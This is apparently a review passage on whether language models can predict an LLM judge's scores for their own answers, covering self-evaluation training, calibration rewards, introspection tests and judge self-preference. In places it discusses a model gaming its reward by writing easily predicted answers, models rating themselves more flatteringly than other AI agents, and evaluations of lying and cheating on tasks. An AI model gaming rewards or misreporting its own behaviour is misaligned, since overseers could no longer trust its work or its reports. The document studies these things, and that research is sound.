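The most unusual test reversed all six criteria in the rubric. On the first, for example, an answer with significant factual errors earned "great" and a fully correct one earned "bad". As before, a single "bad" made the whole grade "bad". A judge that followed these rules would therefore give "bad" to nearly every competent answer, and also to a wrong answer that was clear and on topic.

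Predictions were less accurate than with the normal rubric, but most models still beat random guessing on most datasets. The researchers took this as a sign that the models used an "intrinsic understanding of themselves or the difficulty of the questions" as well as their cards.

The cards can explain why the models beat random guessing under the reversed rubric. Copying the card would raise a model's accuracy, provided the researchers had rebuilt the cards from the reversed grades, as repeating the experiment implies. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that something besides the cards influenced the models. The prediction prompt didn't mention the reversed rubric, so relying on its own sense of difficulty would make a model less accurate. It would expect "great" on an easy question, for which the judge would now give "bad".

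The models' predictions are unlikely to have come from an understanding of themselves. According to the study's appendix, the researchers used a different prompt for this test. It described the report card as feedback on "an arbitrary model", and the task was to predict how well that model would answer. The predicting model had no indication that the report card was its own. It could still judge how hard the question was, but so could any other model. Because the researchers changed the prompt and the rubric at the same time, the test can't show whether the models predicted better when the prompt used "you".

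## Predicting the score after answering

Zhang and colleagues measured how well two small base models predict a judge's marks for answers they have just written, then trained the models to predict them better. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As in the AK-47 case, the model marked its own answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and GPT-5.4 then marked the answer without seeing the model's marks.

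The researchers concluded that the model could already predict the judge's scores before training, and that training only drew the ability out. That conclusion depends heavily on how good the untrained model's predictions were.

### The untrained model's predictions

The five headings come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of about 21,000 answers, each marked from 0 to 4 by at least three people. Zhang and colleagues doubled these marks to fit their own scale. They tested Qwen on HelpSteer2's validation prompts and on three sets of open-ended requests: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench.

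The table shows the results before training. The second column is the judge's average mark for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The last column shows how often the judge's mark was among Qwen's five most likely digits.

| Test set | Judge's average mark | Calibration score | Average error (at least) | Judge's mark in top five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 7.1 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 86% |
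| HelpSteer2 | 5.8 | 0.63 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Arena-Hard | 5.1 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 67% |
| WildBench | 5.0 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 67% |

The errors in the fourth column come from working the calibration formula backwards. For HelpSteer2, the unrounded score is 0.632, and its square root is 0.795. That is 0.205 short of a perfect 1, or about 1.8 points on the nine-point scale. The true average error is at least this large, because squaring gives a mix of small and large errors a better score than a uniform error with the same average.

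Qwen's predictions were most accurate where the judge gave the highest marks and least accurate where it gave the lowest. A model that predicted high marks for everything would produce the same pattern. The untrained model predicted the same marks for the AK-47 answer and the flashcard answer: 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. If it had predicted these marks for every WildBench request, the first three would have been about three points too high on average. The researchers describe the untrained predictions as noisy and often overconfident.

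### Could fixed marks do as well?

The untrained model's lead over random guessing varies between the test sets. Filling in the five marks with random digits would earn a calibration score of about 0.27 on average if the judge gave only 0s and 9s, and about 0.53 if it gave only 4s and 5s. Qwen scored above that range on HelpSteer2 and AlpacaEval. Its scores of 0.52 and 0.50 on the other two sets fall inside the range, so its lead over chance there depends on how widely the judge's marks were spread, which the study doesn't report.

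The study doesn't test a constant predictor, which would give every answer the same five marks, one for each heading. The human marks in HelpSteer2 give a rough estimate of its score. When doubled, these marks have standard deviations of about 2.5 for helpfulness and for correctness, 1.3 for coherence, 1.4 for complexity and 1.5 for verbosity, an average of 1.86. The best fixed mark for a heading has an average error no larger than the standard deviation, so the best five marks would have an average error of at most 1.86. That gives a calibration score of at least 0.63, which is the untrained model's score.

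On the top-five measure, always choosing the same five digits for a given heading could also beat the 50% expected from random digits. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report, choosing 4 to 8 for the first three headings and 2 to 6 for the other two would include at least 80% of the human marks. Qwen's digits included 77% of the judge's marks.

Neither estimate is a direct comparison. People gave the HelpSteer2 marks, mostly to answers by NVIDIA's models, and GPT-5.4 may spread its marks for Qwen's answers differently. The doubled human marks are always even and never reach 9, so a set of five digits is more likely to include them. Fixed marks might therefore do worse than Qwen on the real test. Even so, a calibration score of 0.63 doesn't show that the untrained model could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

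### Training a model to predict correctness

Among the earlier methods for questions with known solutions, the closest to the one that Zhang and colleagues used is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

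reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A correct answer with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

Damani and colleagues proved that a model maximizes such a reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's probability of being correct, *p*, as its confidence. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence always comes with an accurate prediction, but its reward is 0. The result depends on the penalty having a limit. Under the common logarithmic penalty, which has none, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer would be better.

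The team tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error of 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy. RLCR also made the model modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 0.5, the model scored 0.54 before training and 0.69 after RLCR. A separate classifier trained on finished answers scored 0.66 on the same questions, but on mathematics it beat plain RLCR, 0.78 to 0.67.

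In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used self-prediction mainly as a training exercise. During training, the model finishes its answer, writes an evaluation of it, and predicts the rewards for correctness and format. It also gets a reward for accurate predictions, which falls by the same amount for each point of error. After training, the model stops at the end of its answer, without writing the evaluation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models averaged 67.9% with the full method and 66.1% without the reward for accurate predictions. The published tests measure only the answers, so they don't show how well the models could predict their rewards on new problems.

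Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, removed the written evaluation. They chose a token, one of the units of text a model reads and writes, that the model never normally uses. They measure the probability the model gives to this token coming right after its answer, and train the model to make that probability higher after correct solutions than after wrong ones. Even after a correct solution, the target probability is only about two in a million, so the model almost never writes the token and its answers hardly change.

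Yang and colleagues measured success by combining the model's accuracy on its correct solutions with its accuracy on its wrong ones, so that giving every solution the same verdict scores 0. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 32.9 out of 100 when it gave its verdicts in words and 79.6 with the trained token. On general reasoning questions, where another language model checked the answers, a different Qwen model reached only 65 to 70 during training. They suspected that the Qwen model was weaker at these questions and that the model checking the answers made too many mistakes.

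### Training a model to predict the judge's marks

Zhang and colleagues call their own method Self-Evaluation Elicitation. It alternates between two phases, 15 times over, using the same 160 prompts from HelpSteer2.

The first phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, each with its five predicted marks, and GPT-5.4 marks the answers. If the predictions are missing or in the wrong format, the reward is −1. Otherwise,

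reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × calibration score

Quality is the judge's average mark for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. The model also has to predict the marks for complexity and verbosity, but quality leaves these out because a higher mark for them isn't necessarily better.

The wrong AK-47 answer shows how quality and calibration combine into the reward. The judge's marks of 2, 1 and 8 gave a quality of 0.41, and the calibration score was 0.39, so the reward was 0.40. Predicting the judge's marks perfectly would have raised it to 0.59. After training, the model gave a correct answer that received marks of 8, 9 and 9, with a calibration score of 0.83 and a reward of 0.92. Improving the answer raised the reward much more than accurately predicting bad marks would have.

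The proof for RLCR concerns the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't carry over to this reward. In principle, a model could raise its reward by writing answers whose marks are easy to predict. A rise of 0.1 in the calibration score makes up for a loss of about 0.4 points in the average quality mark. There is no sign that this happened, since the judge's quality marks rose slightly during training.

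In the second phase, the researchers fine-tune the model on up to 400 of its own answers from the first phase, replacing its predicted marks with the judge's. Only the five score tokens count towards the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The model therefore learns to predict the judge's marks without learning to copy the answers.

Most of the judge's marks fall in the middle of the scale, so a random selection of answers would include few with very good or very bad marks. To balance the selection, the researchers divide the scale into five bands (0–1, 2–3 and so on up to 8–9) for each of the five headings, which makes 25 groups, and take one answer from each group in turn until they have enough. This gives the model more practice at predicting extreme marks, which it would get wrong if it habitually predicted the middle.

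The two phases alternate because reinforcement learning changes the model's answers. A model that learned to predict scores for its early answers might predict them wrongly for its later ones.

### What the training changed

The table gives the calibration scores before and after training. The middle column for each model gives the scores for a comparison method the researchers adapted from RLCR. This method uses the same reward as their first phase but has no second phase, and it uses about 5,000 prompts instead of 160. Llama-3-8B-Base is an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta.

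| Test set | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, adapted RLCR | Qwen, full method | Llama, untrained | Llama, adapted RLCR | Llama, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| WildBench | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

On HelpSteer2, Qwen's rise from 0.63 to 0.73 lowers the minimum average error from 1.8 points to 1.3. The full method did better than the adapted RLCR for both models on every test set, and it matched RLCR's final scores with about a twelfth as many prompts, counting repeats. The comparison runs used a larger batch size (more prompts per training step), but Qwen kept most of its advantage when the researchers reran the full method at that size.

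A model's calibration score can rise because its predictions improve or because its answers improve enough to earn the scores it was already predicting. In the AK-47 example, the trained model's prediction differed from the untrained model's by one point, on complexity. The calibration score rose from 0.39 to 0.83 almost entirely because the answer was now correct. The untrained model's prediction would have scored 0.79 if paired with the new answer.

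The question about the flashcard program is better evidence. The trained model's answer was still mediocre, and the judge gave it 5, 4, 8, 3 and 7. This time the model predicted 5, 5, 7, 4 and 6, within one point on every heading. The WildBench results also point to better predictions, because the calibration score rose by 0.10 while the judge's average mark for quality rose by less than 0.1 points out of 9.

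Better predictions could still mean that the model had only replaced its usual marks with a more suitable set. If the HelpSteer2 marks followed a bell curve with the standard deviations given above, fixed marks would get a calibration score of about 0.70, not far below the trained model's 0.73. The best evidence against this explanation is a chart of calibration scores against the judge's marks, in which the untrained model did worst at very high and very low marks but the trained model did about equally well across the scale. Fixed marks can't be close to both high and low marks for the same heading, so the trained model must have been separating some good answers from bad ones, or at least easy requests from hard ones.

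The researchers also retrained Qwen without parts of the method. When they chose the fine-tuning examples at random instead of balancing them, the calibration score dropped by 0.02 on three test sets and by 0.01 on Arena-Hard. When they trained the model on the whole response instead of only the score tokens, its answers got worse on all four sets.

The most informative test left out reinforcement learning and only fine-tuned the model on the judge's marks. The model's calibration score was 0.61 on Arena-Hard and 0.60 on WildBench, almost the same as with the full method. Fine-tuning alone therefore seems to produce nearly all the improvement in calibration on these benchmarks.

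The same test conflicts with the claim that the second phase leaves the answer untouched. When the model was trained without reinforcement learning, the judge rated the quality of its answers lower than the untrained model's on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 points out of 9. Only the score tokens counted towards the loss, but the model uses the same parameters to write its answers, so training it to predict scores can also change what it writes. In the full method, reinforcement learning made up for the drop. The drop was also much less apparent in direct comparisons, where the judge still preferred the new answers to the untrained model's nearly half the time.

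### Marks from judges not used in training

A model trained on GPT-5.4's marks might learn only how that judge marks answers. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen's predictions with the marks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same answers.

| Judge | HelpSteer2, untrained | HelpSteer2, full method | WildBench, untrained | WildBench, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
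| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Qwen's predictions of both new judges' scores improved on these sets and on the other two, as did Llama's. On WildBench, the trained Qwen model's predictions matched Gemini's scores slightly better than those of the judge used in training. The researchers take these results as evidence that the model learned a general notion of quality rather than one judge's preferences.

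The results count against the idea that the model only memorised GPT-5.4's quirks. But if the untrained model gave most answers scores that were too high for every judge, simply lowering them would also bring them closer to all three judges' scores. Different judges may also share biases, so a prediction can match all their scores without being right about the answer's quality.

### Drawn out or taught?

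Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting a judge is an ability "to be surfaced rather than installed". They argue that the untrained model already predicted better than chance, that 160 prompts were enough to improve its predictions, and that the improvement carried over to other judges. They see the same pattern in other researchers' findings that about a thousand examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant, and that reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to do things it could already do.

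The small number of prompts, 160, understates how much feedback the model received. GPT-5.4 marked up to 19,200 of the model's answers, and the second phase used up to 6,000 training examples with 30,000 of the judge's marks. The improvement extended to new requests, which is still notable because all those examples came from the same 160 prompts. But 30,000 marks are enough to teach a model how generous a judge is and which marks it usually gives under each heading.

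Llama's results support the claim less strongly than Qwen's. Its untrained scores of 0.38 on Arena-Hard and 0.37 on WildBench may be no better than random digits would get, and its largest gain, from 0.50 to 0.75 on HelpSteer2, came with a rise of almost two points in the judge's average mark for its answers. Training may have revealed an ability that bad marking habits had hidden, but the scores would look much the same if the model had learned most of that ability during training.

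Part of the disagreement comes from treating the prediction as a single ability. To predict a score, a model must have some sense of which answers are better and know how the judge turns quality into numbers. A base model could have learned the first from its original training text. The prompt didn't mention a judge, so the model must have learned GPT-5.4's particular standard from the examples or from later training.

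Researchers could separate the two by using a few of the judge's marks to correct the untrained model's usual error under each heading, then testing the corrected predictions on new answers. If these predictions were about as accurate as the trained model's, and clearly more accurate than fixed marks, the untrained model already had the sense of quality. If they were no more accurate than fixed marks, training probably supplied it. Zhang and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the correlation between predicted and actual marks.

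The evidence also comes from only two small models, with one training run for each version. The full method beats the adapted RLCR on every test set, so chance probably does not explain all of its lead, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between versions could easily disappear in a second run. No people rated the models' answers, so the results show that the trained models agree better with LLM judges, but not whether they have become better at recognising what people would call a good answer.

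## Whether the prediction rests on self-knowledge

A model that accurately predicts a judge's scores for its own answers may know something about itself, or it may be doing what any competent reader could do. To show that it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack, it has to predict those scores better than a second model with the same evidence.

### Predicting well without self-knowledge

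Suppose a model answers six requests. Three ask for explanations of familiar topics, and a judge scores the answers 8, 7 and 8. The other three are competition mathematics problems, and the judge scores those answers 2, 3 and 2. If the model predicted 8 for every explanation and 2 for every mathematics problem, it would be exactly right four times and one point off twice, and its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the judge's scores. This requires only the general knowledge that models like it explain familiar topics well and fail at hard mathematics, and that judges mark wrong answers down. Any other model with that knowledge could make the same predictions.

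Suppose the model knows the method for the last problem and earns a 9 on it. A second model that has seen the same record of past marks would still predict 2. If the first model predicts 9, and keeps predicting such exceptions correctly, it is using information the record doesn't contain. The test therefore depends on questions where a model does better or worse than its peers would.

When the prediction comes after the answer, the second model must also see the finished text. Both models can check the arithmetic, notice a missing step and guess how the judge will rate the formatting. But the text doesn't show how the first model produced the answer. A model may give two conflicting claims nearly equal probability before stating one of them confidently. If that uncertainty influenced its prediction, the model could expect a low score where an outside reader would see no reason for one.

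*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection more strictly. A model learns a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. A model that says the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 is not introspecting, because many models could work that out. The researchers concede that the stronger model's failure isn't proof of introspection, since it may have missed something the evidence implied.

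### Training two models on the same behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested their idea on very short outputs. For instance, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it for the next country in the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model's actual response is "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

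Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.5%.

They also trained each model on the same number of examples of the other's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5% of the time. Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4o itself. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general predictive ability can't fully explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off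 after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without giving it any new examples of predictions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

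Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. On this account, Llama works out internally what it would answer, then reads off the second letter. Critics could object that asking for "the second letter of your response" is then hardly different from asking for "the second letter of the next country", and that answering takes an extra step but no insight. Llama would still have an advantage, because only Llama can run the computation that produces its guess at the next country. But the advantage would show only that Llama can compute the start of an answer without writing it down, which is different from knowing which subjects it is good at.

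A judge's mark usually depends on far more than the start of an answer. Even after training, the models were poor at predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. To predict the mark for an unwritten essay in this way, a model would have to simulate hundreds of words and then grade them.

The advantage also came almost entirely from training. In an online discussion, the researchers said that, apart from Llama, the untrained models showed no strong tendency to predict their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce privileged access to short outputs, but it gives little reason to expect such access in a model that is only prompted for a score.

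### Predicting general habits

A model could predict its scores without simulating an answer if it knew its own habits, such as a tendency to make up references. Blandfort and Pawar tested this kind of self-knowledge with nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. The twelve entries were six small and mid-sized models and two versions of each of three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), one with reasoning and one without.

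For each model, the researchers measured how often a behaviour occurred in different situations, then checked whether the predicted rates rose and fell with the measured ones. The table gives the average correlations for five sources of prediction. The last column covers only the capability evaluation, which concerns how well models do in different subjects. Of the nine evaluations, it is the closest to a judge's marks for correctness.

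| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| The average of what other models predicted about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
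| The average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Showing a model the exact questions improved its predictions, but asking about "you" didn't help. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. Each model's predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). Models that saw their own measured rates in other situations reached +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behaviour better from the same records, reaching +0.28.

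A model can show self-knowledge only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only 4% of the reliable variation in the capability results was specific to a model, because most models find the same subjects hard. On some evaluations of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the share was as high as 97%. The failure to find self-knowledge is therefore stronger evidence about agents' behaviour than about capability. However, the agent results are harder to interpret because a model that saw only the start of a task also had to predict how a long interaction would unfold. If judges' scores mostly reflect how hard the questions are, even a model with self-knowledge would have little chance to show it.

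Models' predictions from the exact questions still had a small correlation (+0.12) with their own behaviour after the researchers accounted for other models' average behaviour. Most of this correlation came from two of the nine evaluations. It may reflect self-knowledge, but the models could also have used information in the questions that wasn't captured by the other models' average behaviour.

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general made their predictions more flattering but no more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only a description, and 0.09 when they had the exact questions. On capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

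Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted rates of behaviour over many attempts, whereas a judge usually scores a single answer. The study is therefore more relevant to predictions made before answering, when the model also has to estimate how it typically performs. It is less relevant to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen3-4B-Base could see a particular answer.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict what was in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The improvement in prediction did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

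### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied the two-model test to more varied behaviour. They collected odd responses to real users' requests and tried to find the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two values in the code were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

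The task was to predict whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, using 23,944 examples of each model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not trained on these examples, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

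This result conflicts with an earlier one that Karvonen and colleagues cite, in which Li and colleagues found privileged access in the same two models on a narrower task. The prompt contained a planted hint, such as a statement that a professor favours option B, and the model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder's team had found no such advantage on hints with GPT-4o and Llama 70B.

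Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Privileged access may appear with some models and tasks but not others. Or, when the task is broad, it may appear only with more data, because a model must learn how it generally behaves before any private information can improve its predictions. If so, a larger training set could still reveal an advantage on their task.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report evidence more favourable to self-knowledge in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had a model explain its answer, then measured how much the explanation helped other models predict its behaviour. For comparison, they used explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. In every model family they tested, a model's own explanations helped more, even when the model from another family was stronger.

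The advantage may depend on the task. Mayne and colleagues' models explained how they had classified items described in structured tables. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, and the untrained models' explanations did not help predictors. Predicting a judge's score for an essay seems closer to the open-ended case, although neither experiment asked anyone to predict a score.

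### Predicting correctness

The closest comparison to judge prediction is in *Generalized Correctness Models*, where Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were correct. The models wrote free-form answers, and an LLM judge with the answer key marked them right or wrong. The models were therefore predicting a judge's verdict, though a much simpler one than a helpfulness score.

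When the models saw only the question, they predicted about equally well, whichever model was going to answer. In one comparison, Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. When they also saw the finished answer, Qwen predicted the verdicts better than Llama did, even for Llama's own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, since it scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama scored 78.3%.

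Training on other models' results also improved predictions. When the researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models together, it was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than versions trained only on the results of the model they were predicting. If accuracy depended mainly on each model's private information, adding the other models' results should have helped less.

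Averages like these can hide self-knowledge if models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another one as it read the question. They did not ask the models themselves for predictions.

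On the full test sets, classifiers that used the model's own activity had little or no advantage. The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, classifiers that used the model's own activity did about 5% better, for every combination of model and dataset. They still had no advantage on mathematics.

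The selection makes the test harder for the outside model. On these questions, any sign that the outside model will succeed means that the other model will fail, so a classifier that relied on such signs would be misled. The 5% advantage is therefore larger than it would be on ordinary questions. But selection alone can't easily explain why the advantage appeared for facts and not for mathematics. The most likely explanation is that a model's activity partly reflects whether it has stored a particular fact, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be detected from any model's activity.

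Even if a model has the relevant information, it may not use it when it states a prediction. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* gives some evidence that a model can use it. When the researchers altered the internal signals linked to Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty, its stated confidence changed while its accuracy stayed largely the same. The summary of the results includes no comparison with a second model, so another model might still have predicted Llama's uncertainty from the questions.

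*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* tested models without asking them about themselves. Models could answer a question or hand it to a teammate, and the goal was for the two to get as many right as possible. Most models tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation was never higher than 0.32, and some of it may have come from surface cues such as the length of the question. Several models still did better than chance after the researchers accounted for some of these cues, but other cues may have gone unnoticed.

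The same project tested whether models could predict their own answers. It told a model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it had answered before. The newer models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the answer had been lost, but overall success was limited, and some models may simply have chosen more randomly.

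Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used scores closer to those a judge gives without an answer key. In one of their training tasks, a judge rated a model's behaviour in a long conversation from 1 to 10 for traits such as self-preservation. The researchers changed something partway through the conversation, and the model had to predict the new score without seeing the full conversation. Training on this task made two of three models better at answering other questions about their own behaviour and made the third worse.

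The main comparison between models used a different task, predicting how likely an edit to the prompt was to change an answer. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour better than Llama did, but self-prediction did have an advantage when Qwen was paired with GPT OSS 20B. The comparison doesn't settle whether a model has an advantage in predicting a judge's score of its own answers, and the judge in the training task rated conduct, not answer quality.

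### What the judge experiments would need

In their experiment on prediction before answering, Ashley and colleagues compared each model with random guessing and with itself under other conditions, but not with a second model predicting the same grades from the same information. The improvements from report cards and fine-tuning therefore can't count as evidence of self-knowledge, since another model could also use the judge's past grades.

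The larger models' unaided predictions are a better place to look for self-knowledge, and the researchers could test them without running any model again. All eleven models predicted grades for the same questions, and the judge graded all their answers, so the researchers could compare each model's predictions with every other model's grades, as Blandfort and Pawar did with behaviour. If Llama 3.1 8B's predictions matched GPT OSS 20B's grades as closely as they matched its own, they would probably reflect how hard the questions were. The most useful questions would be those where the two models earned different grades.

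Testing the report cards would take a new experiment. A second model would predict Llama 3.1 8B's grades from Llama's card, and Llama would predict the second model's grades from that model's card. Both directions are needed because one model may be better at matching questions to the entries on a card.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether another model could predict the marks for Qwen's answers as well as Qwen does. They compared the untrained Qwen with random guessing, and the trained Qwen with versions of the same model trained in other ways. To test for privileged access, they could train Llama-3-8B-Base to predict GPT-5.4's marks for Qwen's answers, on the same answers and marks used to train Qwen, and then reverse the roles. Without this control, they can't rule out that the trained Qwen is good at grading text in general, including its own. Xiao and colleagues' results make that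 explanation more likely, since the better-informed model made better predictions in their study even when the other model had written the answer.

Even if Llama predicted the marks just as well, Zhang and colleagues could still be right that the ability exists before training, because a model can recognise a good answer without knowing anything about itself. If Qwen has a general notion of quality, as they argue, it should also be able to predict the marks for other models' answers, but the experiment tested Qwen only on its own answers.

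## Measuring self-preference apart from answer quality

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. Measuring this requires a reference score to stand in for true quality, such as human ratings, verified correctness or the consensus of other judges.

The simplest measure leaves out the reference score. It takes the average score a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the average it gives to other models' answers. A judge that writes better answers than its rivals will look biased on this measure even if it scores every answer fairly. Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, and then people and both models score all the answers from 1 to 10:

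| Scorer | A's answers | B's answers | Own minus other | Same, minus the gap in human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 6 | | |
| Judge A | 8.5 | 6.5 | +2 | 0 |
| Judge B | 7.5 | 7 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Judge A scores its own answers two points higher than B's, but people also score A's answers two points higher. Judge B scores its own answers lower than A's, so it looks unbiased on the simple measure, but it overrates its own answers by one point and underrates A's by half a point.

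Judge B may still have no self-preference. It might squeeze all its scores into a narrow range, so that any answer people rate 6 gets a 7. A researcher could check by showing it a third model's answers that people also rate 6. If judge B gives those answers a 7 too, it isn't favouring itself. If it gives them 5.5, its self-preference is 1.5 points. In symbols, where S is the judge's score, q is the quality of the answer and E is an average,

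self-preference = E[S | own answer, quality q] − E[S | another model's answer, quality q]

### Comparing a judge with a panel of other judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the consensus of three models as the reference. They showed a judge pairs of answers, one of which it had written, and calculated its own answers' win rate, the share of comparisons in which it preferred them. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 then compared the same answers, and their majority verdict became the "gold judgment". The measure is called the DBG score:

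DBG score = win rate according to the judge − win rate according to the gold judgments

The formula comes from a simple model of judging. If δ is the quality gap between the two answers and b is the judge's bias towards its own, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so the DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). The score isolates this bias only if the judge favours no other answers and the panel's biases are small or cancel out.

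On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers had a gold win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their win rate was 52.3% when Qwen judged and 50.0% when Llama judged, so Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers and Llama overvalued its own by 4.5 points. Without the gold reference, the two judges' figures would suggest that Qwen favoured itself.

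Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version had a score of 2.1, both measured against the same Llama model. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference and make fairer judges.

That conclusion is doubtful, because DBG scores depend on how evenly matched the answers are. A bias of b = 0.5 raises a win rate of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. A judge that can't tell the answers apart distorts the score even more. If it picks at random, its own answers win 50% of the time. If they should win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference for its own answers.

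The panel is also an imperfect reference. On 100 pairs of answers, the gold judgments matched human verdicts 74% of the time.

### Adjusting for how a judge uses the scale

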